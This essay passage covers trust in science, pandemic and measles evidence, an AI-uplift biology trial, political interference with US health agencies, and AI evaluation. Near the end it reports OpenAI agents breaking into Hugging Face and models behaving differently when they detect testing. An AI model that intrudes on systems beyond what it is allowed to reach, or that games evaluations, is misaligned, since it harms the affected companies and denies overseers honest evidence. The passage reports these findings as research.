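Comparing individuals within a country avoids some of these problems, because they all live under the same government. In *Trust in Scientists in Times of Pandemic*, Algan, Cohen and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in 12 countries in four rounds between March and December 2020, and collected about 54,000 responses. They asked people how far they trusted scientists, the government and others, and whether they took precautions such as keeping their distance and avoiding busy places. They combined the answers about precautions into a compliance index from 0 to 1, and adjusted for age,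 income, politics, health and other differences.

| Kind of trust | Difference in compliance index | Difference in share willing to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| In scientists | +0.09 (from 0.73) | +23 points (from 28%) |
| In government | +0.02 (from 0.80) | +10 points (from 47%) |
| In other people | −0.01 (from 0.82) | higher |

The figures in brackets are the averages for people without that kind of trust. Trust in scientists clearly mattered most, and it mattered much more for vaccination than for everyday precautions. Even people who distrusted scientists reported taking most of the precautions.

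People who trusted their government were more likely to follow scientists' recommendations in New Zealand, Germany and Austria, but less likely to in the United States and Brazil, whose presidents, Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, spoke out against restrictions. In those two countries, distrust of politicians seems to have protected people from the politicians' advice. This counts against the premise that distrust does more harm than good, at least if the premise covers every kind of distrust.

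Trusting other people slightly reduced compliance, and a French survey suggests why. People who trusted others were much more likely to expect them to keep their distance voluntarily, so they saw less need for strict rules. This seems to conflict with the comparison of countries, in which trust in other people had the largest effect. The most likely explanation is that a country's level of trust reflects much else about it, including how honestly it is run, while a person's level of trust mostly affects their own choices. *In science we (should) trust* (Bicchieri, Fatas and colleagues, 2021), a nine-country experiment with imaginary characters, also found that what other people do and approve of affected compliance, beyond the effect of any individual characteristic.

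People who trust scientists may differ from those who don't in ways that no survey measures, such as conscientiousness. Algan and colleagues partly accounted for this by following the same people over time. The compliance index was 0.09 higher among people who trusted scientists than among those who didn't, but it fell by only 0.04 when someone lost trust. Perhaps half or more of the gap between the two groups therefore reflects lasting differences between people. Support for restrictions such as school closures, however, changed by 0.07 when a person's trust changed, which was as large as the gap between the two groups.

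In an experiment, the researchers also asked people whether they would wear a mask at home if it were recommended, and randomly varied who made the recommendation. About 20% agreed when it came from the president or prime minister, and about ten percentage points more agreed when it came from the World Health Organization or from Nobel laureates in medicine. In France and Germany, however, the scientists had no clear advantage. Random assignment means that the source of the advice caused the difference, but the question was hypothetical.

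Other surveys have found broadly similar results for trust in scientists. Han (2022), in *Trust in the scientific research community predicts intent to comply*, found that this trust was the best predictor of people's intent to comply in a large international sample. The effects may be smaller when a disease is less frightening. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions* describes a survey of 1,010 Italians about the 2009 influenza pandemic, in which trust in the authorities or the media raised the odds of taking various precautions by only 10 to 20%.

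In France, the share of people who trusted scientists fell from 87% to 70% between March and December 2020. As a rough estimate from the 12-country averages, a fall of that size would lower compliance by only about 0.015 on the index and willingness to get vaccinated by about four percentage points. With a contagious disease, even a few points can determine whether an outbreak grows or dies out.

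### Deaths before and after vaccines

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, matched death records in Ohio and Florida to voter files from 2017. Their data covered 538,159 deaths from 2018 to 2021, including 258,470 during the pandemic. They estimated expected deaths from the years before the pandemic and counted any deaths above that number as excess.

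Before every adult could get a vaccine, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates. The adjusted Republican rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From April to December 2021, when every adult was eligible, deaths were 25.8% above the expected number among Republicans and 18.1% above it among Democrats. The adjusted gap was 7.7 percentage points (95% prediction interval 6.0 to 9.3), so the Republican excess was 43% higher than the Democratic excess.

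The timing is the best reason to think that differences in vaccination explain the gap. Republicans and Democrats differ in many ways that affect health, but most of those differences already existed in 2020, before the gap appeared. The gap was also larger in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. A rival explanation has to involve something that became more deadly for Republicans in mid-2021, such as a new variant that was worse for people with certain illnesses.

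This result is only indirect evidence about trust. The researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, and party membership is only a rough stand-in for trust in scientists. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and Florida had no significant gap over the pandemic as a whole. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. The size of the effect also depends on the method. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 points, or 153% of the Democratic rate. The published version's figure is 43%, mainly because its Democratic rate is much higher. In percentage points, the two estimates are fairly close.

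Comparing individual Republicans with Democrats can also understate the harm, because people who refuse precautions infect neighbours of both parties. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* instead compared counties between October 2020 and February 2021, when few Americans had access to a vaccine. It found that Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning ones. In Brazil, *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities that gave more of their votes to Bolsonaro. Comparing places has a weakness too, since Republican and Democratic counties differ in much more than politics.

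### Measles in 2026

Measles is a useful test of falling vaccine acceptance because both the virus and the vaccine are familiar. On 17 November 2026 the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. A country loses this status when a single chain of infection continues for at least 12 months. El Cronista's *Measles cases in the U.S. top 5,800 in 2026* (2026) reports 5,838 confirmed cases by 19 November, up from 2,289 in all of 2025 and 285 in 2024. Of the 2026 patients, 96% were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, and 646 went to hospital. The federal count includes six deaths, while HealthDay's *After 26 Years, U.S. Loses Its Measles Elimination Status, Report Says* (2026) cites a count of at least ten.

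A fall in vaccination is behind these numbers. *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (McPhillips, Stiles and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of kindergartners with both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. That small drop means the share without both doses grew by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.5%, and measles mostly spreads among those children.

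A simple calculation shows why this matters. In a population with no immunity, one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others, according to KFF's *Measles Elimination Status* (2025). Two doses prevent infection in about 97% of people. If one case would otherwise infect 12 others, the number it infects is:

- at 95.2% coverage: 12 × (1 − 0.952 × 0.97) = 0.92
- at 92.5% coverage: 12 × (1 − 0.925 × 0.97) = 1.23

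An outbreak shrinks when the number is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. With the higher estimate of 18, the results are about 1.4 and 1.8, so coverage would have been too low even in 2019. The calculation ignores adults and assumes that everyone mixes evenly. But unvaccinated families often live near each other, so outbreaks can take hold in one community even when the national average is high. KBIA's *US loses its 'measles elimination status' after more than 25 years* (2026) reports that 39 states are now below the 95% target.

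Distrust is only one possible cause. KFF lists growing doubts about vaccines, declining trust in health authorities, funding and staffing cuts, and mixed messages from federal officials. Federal health officials point to falling vaccination and to rising measles worldwide, which gives unvaccinated travellers more chances to bring the virus home. The recent changes to federal vaccine advice cannot explain the fall in kindergarten coverage up to 2024–25, because those children started school before the current administration took office. The changes might still affect later coverage and the response to the outbreaks.

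### How much AI adds to the hazard

Measles outbreaks can start without AI, so the argument depends on AI making deliberate or accidental releases of more dangerous pathogens more likely. The evidence for that is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to making pathogens. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

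Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further in almost every part of the work, but both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

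The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. It also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence of what AI could do for someone with training. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on written tests of biological protocols and troubleshooting, and that AI developers and governments treat biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks to study. The trial is good evidence that such test scores overstated how much a beginner could do with a model in 2025, but it doesn't show that the danger is negligible now.

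### An invented outbreak

Suppose someone develops a new respiratory virus with help from an AI model and releases it in a large city. Ten people are infected at first, and each infected person infects two others five days later. There is no vaccine yet. The numbers are invented, but the example shows where the response depends on trust, and whose trust matters.

**Detection.** Suppose a hospital doctor notices several patients with an unusual pneumonia and sends samples to a public laboratory. The laboratory has to believe that the doctor's concern is worth investigating, the national health agency has to believe the laboratory, and ministers have to believe the agency. New infections double every five days, from 10 at the start to 160 on day 20 and 640 on day 30. If an official holds back the laboratory's report from day 20 to day 30, the response begins with four times as many new infections.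 Public trust in science hardly matters at this stage, unless sick people avoid hospitals. Bollyky and colleagues report that during the West African Ebola epidemic, youth leaders, pastors and imams in Liberia trained to check households every day and identify infected people. Families might have hidden sick relatives from officials they did not know.

**Attribution.** Investigators try to find out whether the virus is natural, who released it and whether AI was involved. Intelligence services and forensic laboratories have to convince their own government and others. The AI company may have records of what the attacker asked, but investigators need to believe that those records are complete. A delay in attribution doesn't directly infect anyone, since doctors can treat patients without knowing who made the virus. But it leaves the attacker free to try again, and blaming the wrong country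 could start a war. Public doubts about the virus's origin can also affect later steps. Algan and colleagues cite research from ten countries linking women's lower willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine to disputed beliefs about where the pandemic came from.

**Public warning.** The health agency tells everyone in the city to stay at home where possible and wear masks. For this to work, millions of people have to believe the warning, including many who distrust the government. Suppose that people who heed it infect 60% fewer others, and people who ignore it don't change their behavior. The warning takes effect on day 30, when there are 640 new infections every five days.

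| Share of people who heed the warning | People infected by each case | New infections per five days, 50 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.92 | about 280 |
| 80% | 1.04 | about 950 |
| 70% | 1.16 | about 2,800 |

If 70% of people follow the advice instead of 90%, the outbreak is ten times as large after 50 days. Surveys suggest a fall in trust would usually reduce that share by less than 20 points, but even a few points would matter here because the effects compound. Trust would matter much less if the virus were more contagious. If each case would otherwise infect four people, the outbreak would grow quickly even with 90% of people following the advice, and the city would need stronger measures.

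The agency can improve its chances by choosing who gives the warning. Judging by the mask experiment, a respected scientist would persuade more people than the president in most countries, though probably not in France. Having politicians give the warning is especially risky if they have dismissed similar advice before.

To get tested, people with symptoms have to believe that the test works and that the authorities will not misuse the result. A positive test may cost them two weeks' wages, and officials will want to know who they have met. Testing therefore requires trust in government as well as in science. *A cross-sectional international study shows confidence in public health scientists* (Goldfinch and Taplin, 2022) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people each in the United States, Hong Kong and Japan. Trust in government predicted whether people used a contact-tracing app, but did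 not reliably predict mask-wearing or distancing. Without the other precautions, one infected person who avoids testing could lead to 2 infections after five days, 4 more after ten and 8 more after fifteen, for a total of 14.

**Acceptance of countermeasures.** Several months later, a company produces a vaccine. The drug regulator has to convince doctors that it is safe, and doctors have to convince their patients. If each case infects two others, the outbreak shrinks once more than half the population is immune, so about 56% of people would need to take a vaccine that protects 90% of recipients. In a December 2020 survey by Algan and colleagues, about 70% of people in Britain, Australia and Brazil said they would probably accept a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 36% in France and Poland. At those rates, the vaccine alone would end this outbreak in Britain, Australia and Brazil, but not in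 France or Poland. Stated intentions can change once people see others vaccinated. In Sierra Leone, community teams working with the World Health Organization increased acceptance of Ebola vaccine trials during the outbreak.

A country could recover from some of these failures. If the warning fails and the vaccine succeeds, many people will die needlessly, but the outbreak will still end.

### Trust in the wrong science

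More trust would not always improve this response, because people can trust the wrong source. In *Misplaced trust*, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) ran four online experiments with 532, 472, 605 and 382 Americans. They showed participants false claims, including one that an invented virus was a bioweapon, some with scientific references and some without. People who trusted science were more likely to believe and share the false claims when they came with references.

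Some accounts of the experiments confuse this with a different finding. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary, people who trust science were more likely to believe such claims than people who do not. The paper's abstract instead compares how people who trust science responded to two kinds of claim. The difference matters because distrust did not protect people. Matthew Warren of the British Psychological Society's research digest writes that participants with little trust in science tended to believe the false claims whether or not they looked scientific. The researchers told The Journalist's Resource that they do not conclude that trust in science is risky, only that applying it too broadly leaves people vulnerable to pseudoscience.

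The experiments were artificial because participants read about an imaginary virus and had nothing to lose by believing the claim. In a real outbreak, people would also hear from doctors, relatives and rival experts. But they might encounter the same kind of false claim about a bioweapon while investigators were trying to determine the virus's source. *Who Speaks for Science?* argues that people who accept bad science often trust science but cannot tell real experts from imitators. If so, a population could score highly in surveys of trust and still refuse a good vaccine because of a convincing fake study.

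In the experiments, reminding people to evaluate claims critically reduced their belief in false ones, but reminding them to trust science did not. So a health agency facing a fake study about its vaccine would probably gain little from a general appeal to trust science. It might do better to explain how people can check who carried out the study and whether other scientists have confirmed its findings.

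## Political control over scientific advice

A health agency can rebut a fake study only if its scientists are free to publish what they know. Politicians can take away that freedom while leaving the agency's laboratories open, and the agency may keep its budget and reputation for some time after its advice has stopped being honest. This would be a weakening of the kind the third premise describes, but it would not show up in budgets or opinion polls at first.

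Changing, suppressing or pre-selecting what experts report is interference, but overruling their advice is not.

### Where policy ends and interference begins

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the American government on vaccines since 1964. *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), a court filing for the Trump administration, describes the committee's normal procedure. Small groups review the evidence, the committee votes in public, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts, modifies or rejects its recommendation. Rejecting a recommendation because the vaccine costs too much is a policy decision, whereas telling the committee to report a side effect that it did not find interferes with its scientific advice.

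Real cases are often less clear, because official advice mixes facts with judgements about what matters. In the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump complains that the CDC under President Joe Biden let a teachers' union edit its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. He argues that the guidance kept many schools partly closed even though the best evidence showed that children were unlikely to spread the virus or become seriously ill. Trump does not specify what the edits changed, so his account doesn't show whether the union interfered with the science. Persuading the CDC to exaggerate how often children infect others would have been interference, but winning extra protection for teachers with health problems would have been ordinary lobbying over policy.

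In Trump's second example, the National Marine Fisheries Service based an official opinion on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale, although it thought the projection "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the opinion. Officials may reasonably be cautious about a rare animal, but they mislead people if they present the cautious number as the scientists' best estimate. Trump's account doesn't suggest that a politician ordered the use of the worst-case projection, so keeping politicians away from scientists would not have prevented it.

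Appointments are probably the hardest cases to judge, because a minister has to choose somebody and every choice reflects a view of who is qualified. The choice becomes pre-selection when the minister picks people for the answer they will give. Since motives are difficult to prove, American law instead requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced.

### The means of control

Replacing the advisers is the most visible way to control scientific advice. Its effects last, because a minister who has chosen every member of a panel for their opinions may never need to edit the panel's reports.

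Editing is harder to detect because outsiders usually see only the final version. Suppose a government laboratory writes that an AI model gives "substantial" help to someone making a pathogen, and an official changes that to "some". The sentence may still be defensible, but a minister who reads it will probably worry less.

Officials can also delay or withhold scientific advice without changing its text. In the hypothetical outbreak described earlier, delaying one laboratory report by ten days quadrupled the number of new infections. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticizes bans on publishing in foreign journals. Such bans work in a similar way, as does removing public data.

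Control over grants takes effect years before there are findings to suppress, by changing which questions researchers study. If they expect an official to refuse to fund a subject, most will choose another, and eventually few or no unwelcome findings will be produced.

Political interference also encourages self-censorship. A scientist who has seen a colleague lose a job over a forecast may drop the most alarming scenario from her own, even though nobody has asked her to. Her decision leaves no memo or deleted paragraph, so the known cases of interference must understate the total. But a scientist may also drop a scenario because it is a bad one, so its absence alone doesn't show self-censorship. Staff surveys, or drafts that changed after a threat, would be better evidence.

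### South Africa and antiretroviral drugs

Researchers have seldom tried to quantify the harm from political control of a scientific question. The best-known attempt concerns South Africa, where about 5.5 million people had HIV in the mid-2000s. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki said that zidovudine, an HIV drug, was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, which helps stop mothers passing HIV to their babies, although the manufacturer had offered it free. It also obstructed grants from the Global Fund, which pays for treatment in poorer countries.

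Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared how many people received treatment between 2000 and 2005 with how many could have. They used each year's AIDS deaths as a stand-in for the number of people who needed treatment. They then multiplied the deaths by the gap between feasible and actual coverage:

| Year | AIDS deaths | Share treated | Share who could have been treated | Lives lost |
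|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

A "life lost" here is someone who died about 6.7 years earlier than they would have with treatment, for a total of 2.2 million years of life lost. The researchers made a similar calculation for newborns, assuming that 60,000 babies a year caught HIV from their mothers and that nevirapine would have prevented 47% of the infections among those it reached. On this basis, they estimated that about 35,500 babies became infected because the programme started late and stayed small, which meant the loss of another 1.6 million years of life.

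The fourth column of the table has the least certain numbers, because nobody can observe what a willing government would have achieved. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed a maximum of 50% coverage, well below the 85% that Botswana reached and the 71% in Namibia. With a maximum of 40%, the estimate falls to 226,800 lives, and with 70% it rises to 503,300. Using lower estimates of AIDS deaths instead would give 240,000. The researchers changed one assumption at a time, and combining the 40% maximum with the lower estimates of deaths would give very roughly 160,000.

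Botswana and Namibia are also much smaller than South Africa, where a large programme might have taken longer to build even under a president who wanted one. However, the free nevirapine and the obstructed grants, including one of $72 million for the province of KwaZulu-Natal, are good evidence that money was not the main obstacle.

Nicoli Nattrass made a separate estimate by comparing the country with one of its provinces, the Western Cape, which defied national policy and provided the drugs. If the national government had provided them at the same rate, it could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007, according to *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, an article on the campaign site AIDSTruth. The two totals agree less closely than they appear to, because Nattrass's covers a longer period. But they use different comparisons, and both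 imply that the delay caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Mbeki's refusal does not perfectly fit the definition of interference, because he had the right to set health policy and made little secret of rejecting what most scientists told him. But the cause of AIDS is a question of fact, and winning an election gives a president no special knowledge of it. The estimate shows how much harm a government can do when politicians overrule scientists on such questions. It is little guide to the harm done by milder acts, such as dismissing a committee. Public distrust of science had little to do with the delay, which Chigwedere and colleagues blame on a small number of leaders.

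### The American vaccine committee

Although ACIP is an advisory committee, most private insurers and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, must cover the vaccines it recommends. The federal government also uses its list to decide which vaccines to buy for children.

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the federal vaccine advisory committee. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, a newsletter from Children's Health Defense. That group has tried to join the lawsuit over the committee. Siri, a lawyer who defends the dismissals, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety and that the new ones brought at least some balance.

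Financial ties can distort advice, so Kennedy's stated reason was a legitimate one to raise. But it would justify removing only those of the 17 members who had such ties. It also would not justify appointing people who know less about vaccines.

On 5 January 2026 Jim O'Neill, the CDC's acting director, signed a memo that cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11. The committee had not recommended the change, even though Kennedy had already replaced its members.

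The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, which had sued in July 2025, added both changes to their case. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the memo, 13 of the 15 new appointments and the votes from three committee meetings. He concluded that the government had probably broken the law on how agencies make decisions. In his view, it had rebuilt the committee without the rigorous screening given to earlier members, and had changed the childhood schedule without consulting its members. History of Vaccines reports that he found only about six of the 15 appointees had meaningful experience with vaccines.

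The government has some reasonable objections to the ruling. Woodward and Zorn argue that the appointments harm no one, because a recommendation has no force until the CDC director adopts it. They add that Murphy suspended even members he had not found unqualified, and that judges will now vet advisers across the government. Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, told The Defender that he did not see how a judge was qualified to assess them. Siri complains that the government's lawyers never gave the court the members' CVs, so Murphy may have relied on an incomplete record.

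These objections concern the court's powers and its evidence. They do little to explain why the government set the usual screening aside.

The appeals court has also been sceptical of the ruling. At a hearing in October 2026, one judge said he could not tell what authority Murphy had relied on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The government has appealed only against the suspension of the members, so the older childhood schedule stays in force for now whatever the court decides.

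The committee has too few members to vote and has not met since December 2025. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Zorn told the appeals court any new appointments could also be blocked. Siri, who supports Kennedy's aims, thinks the health department could have appointed a new panel at any time. Experts interviewed by The Guardian agree and say that nothing prevents Kennedy from following the proper procedure, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*. The CDC invited nominations on 30 October, and Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* gives the next meeting's dates as 24 to 26 February 2027.

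Murphy, Kennedy and the department share responsibility for the gap. Murphy's order stopped the committee from giving advice, but Kennedy's shortcuts gave him grounds to issue it, and the department waited more than seven months to look for replacements. The lawsuit restored the previous advice fairly quickly, but a court cannot write recommendations for new vaccines.

The administration also fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025. A president may replace an agency head who will not carry out his policies, so whether the firing was interference depends on the reason. The next month, Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had wanted her to commit in advance to approving the new panel's recommendations. Kennedy denied it. If her account is true, he was asking her to endorse findings that did not yet exist, which would be interference even though the director has the final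 say.

### Two executive orders

Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* in May 2025. His main reasons were that public confidence in scientists had fallen, that most researchers believed many published results could not be reproduced, and that some leading scientists had falsified data. Pew's surveys also found a fall in confidence, and scientists raised the problem of reproducibility years before Trump did.

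Much of the order would improve any agency. It tells officials to publish the data and computer models behind important decisions, to explain how uncertain their conclusions are, and to protect employees with dissenting scientific opinions. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes Marlo Lewis calling the order a "sea-change in national policy".

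Critics object mostly to who enforces the rules. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee, usually a political one, to oversee the investigation of alleged violations and the correction of scientific information. The appointee can also refer employees for discipline, and "may" consult officials with scientific expertise but does not have to. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, complains in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order contains nothing to prevent political interference before findings are released, a problem scientists often reported in Trump's first term.

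The protection for dissenters addresses part of this complaint, but a political appointee also decides whether anyone has violated that protection. An administration that wanted reproducible science without controlling the results could have given the job to a panel of career scientists, or at least required the appointee to consult one.

Under one rule that is especially relevant to catastrophes, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. This is a sensible response to the whale case, but planning for an engineered pandemic also means taking seriously an event that is unlikely in any given year. An agency could argue that such a scenario is pertinent, but its staff might still leave it out to avoid a complaint. No public case shows that this has happened.

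In August 2025, Trump issued the second order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025). He argues in it that taxpayers have funded political projects and research that nobody can reproduce, and that too much grant money goes to university overheads. He also says that COVID-19 likely came from a Wuhan laboratory that did American-funded work on viruses. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but the concern is serious, because political oversight could reduce the hazard itself if it stopped dangerous experiments.

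Under this order, a senior appointee reviews grants before agencies award them. The appointee must use "independent judgment" and may not routinely defer to peer reviewers, the outside scientists who assess proposals. Grants must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and agencies are to write contracts that let them end a grant when those priorities change. *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants* (Yvette Seger, 2025), published by a federation of biology societies, calls the order the latest attempt to subvert peer review.

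An elected government may decide to spend more on cancer and less on astronomy, and peer reviewers have no special authority over that choice. But they know better than an appointee whether a particular experiment would work. The order requires at least one expert to review each scientific proposal, but it lets the appointee overrule the expert on either question. It does not require a public explanation, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a decision was based on spending priorities or scientific merit.

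A trial court's judgment effectively bars the government from terminating existing grants solely because of the president's current priorities. *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend that judgment while the government appeals. The judgment protects only existing grants, so applicants for new ones still have a reason to guess what an appointee will like.

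In March 2025 the health department announced that it would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000 and save $1.8 billion a year. A government may legitimately want a smaller department, and cutting staff is political interference only if officials choose people or teams because of what they report. But cuts made for any reason can weaken preparedness if they remove staff such as outbreak investigators.

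### Did interference lower trust?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of 1,650 American adults, 67% were confident that career scientists at the federal health agencies were providing trustworthy information about public health. Only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders, and 5% were "very confident" in them. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the centre, told *Scientific American* that people seem to have noticed a possible discrepancy between what the scientists would say and what the leaders do say.

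The centre has asked similar questions for years. The table shows the share of adults who were confident in each source. It combines the February survey with the centre's later results (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026):

| | Sept 2024 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 72% | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 73% | 67% | 62% | 59% |
| National Institutes of Health | 74% | 67% | 62% | 61% |
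| Own doctor or other provider | 88% | – | 86% | 87% |

Marty Makary, who then ran the Food and Drug Administration, responded to an earlier version of these results by citing a study that found trust in doctors and hospitals had also fallen. But that study covered April 2020 to January 2024, and most of the decline came during the pandemic. Since 2024, people's confidence in their own doctors has barely moved, and Pew found that confidence in scientists was also steady, so something specific to the agencies must have changed.

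Interference may explain some of the fall, but not all of it. About half of the drop between September 2024 and February 2026 had happened by February 2025, when Kennedy was just taking office and before any of the dismissals. Some people probably lost confidence because they expected the new leaders to do badly, or because the other party now ran the agencies. According to the title of an earlier Annenberg release, the slide came mainly from Democrats, which fits both explanations.

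The rest of the drop came later in 2025. Confidence in the National Institutes of Health fell significantly in August, and confidence in the other two agencies did so in December. The CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn that same December, six months after Kennedy dismissed the committee. The timing suggests that changes in the advice may have mattered more to the public than changes in personnel, though a few surveys are not enough to separate the two effects.

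Interference also followed an earlier loss of trust. Confidence in scientists fell in the first two years of the pandemic, mostly among Republicans, and Trump cites that fall in the first sentence of his Gold Standard order. Voters who already distrust scientists are probably less likely to punish a politician for overruling them. Most likely, one group's distrust made interference easier, and the interference then led a different group to lose trust in the agencies. That decline seems to have stopped, but Annenberg's figures show no recovery, despite Kennedy's statement in August 2026 that his department was restoring faith in the agencies.

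People who trust career scientists more than political leaders may be judging trustworthiness quite well, but this could still cause difficulties in an emergency because the leaders usually decide what the agency tells the public. Annenberg asked people whose advice they would accept if the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed about giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine. Forty-two percent chose the Academy and 11% chose the CDC, while 32% were unsure and 16% would accept neither. A professional body can therefore replace some of the CDC's influence, but about half the public would not commit to either.

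### Documented and feared effects

The third premise is well supported for American health agencies since 2025, which have lost experienced leaders, a working vaccine committee and some of the public's confidence. The same can't be assumed of other American agencies or other countries, because nobody has a reliable count of political interference across countries and decades. Mbeki's refusal a quarter of a century ago was far deadlier than any interference yet documented in the United States.

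The best-documented effect on preparedness is reduced access to a flu vaccine. Regulators approved Moderna's mFLUSIVA, the first flu vaccine to use mRNA, for people aged 50 and over on 5 August 2026. Without a vote from ACIP, private insurers do not have to cover it. If ACIP recommended it in January 2027, many plans would not have to cover it until January 2029. In some states, pharmacists may not give a vaccine that the committee has not recommended. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who struggled to find a pharmacy that stocked the vaccine and then paid $40 for it.

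So far the harm is modest. Older flu vaccines remain free, and Medicare, the public insurance for older people, covers the new one, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. The main insurers' association has also promised that until the end of 2027 its members will keep covering everything the committee has already recommended. No study has yet estimated how many illnesses or deaths the lack of new recommendations has caused.

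The CDC could now plausibly take longer to notice a new outbreak, or its scientists could hesitate to report one, but no one has shown either. The measles outbreaks are poor evidence of such effects, because vaccination was falling before Kennedy took office.

A new pandemic vaccine would strain the system much more than a flu shot. Congress shortened the wait for COVID-19 vaccines by requiring insurers to cover them within 15 days of a recommendation from ACIP, but the committee can't recommend a vaccine unless it can vote. In an emergency, the government could buy the doses and give them away, as it did in 2021. It would still have to tell doctors who should get the first doses, and it currently has no working committee to advise it.

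## Who tells governments what AI systems can do

A government whose vaccine committee has stopped meeting can still read the published trials or follow another country's advice. It has fewer alternatives when judging whether a new AI model could help someone attack a power grid, because the company that built the model may hold nearly all the evidence.

Very few of the officials and legislators who govern AI can check a warning about it themselves, so most depend on people they trust who can establish the facts.

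### How AI differs from vaccines and the climate

Companies make most vaccines and run many of the trials. But a company must give a regulator its trial data before selling a vaccine, and universities can later study the people who took it. Climate scientists rely mostly on public weather stations and satellites. When the physicist Richard Muller doubted the official temperature records, he assembled his own from public data and found the official ones were about right.

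An outsider can seldom do this with AI, because the company may never release the system that matters. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report of an inquiry led by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Testing every OpenAI product on the market would not have covered that model.

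Test results and internal records also stay largely inside the companies, and many of the people who can interpret them work there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some of this information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Either can be a good reason, but an outsider who cannot see the information cannot tell whether the reason is good in a particular case.

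Published evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, so a regulator who waits for a careful study will usually get one about an older system. For example, the models in the trial with laboratory beginners, described earlier, were outdated by the time governments could read the results.

Unlike vaccines, AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for deception. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites its earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects what they do. A good result can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it recognised the test.

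### Six sources of advice

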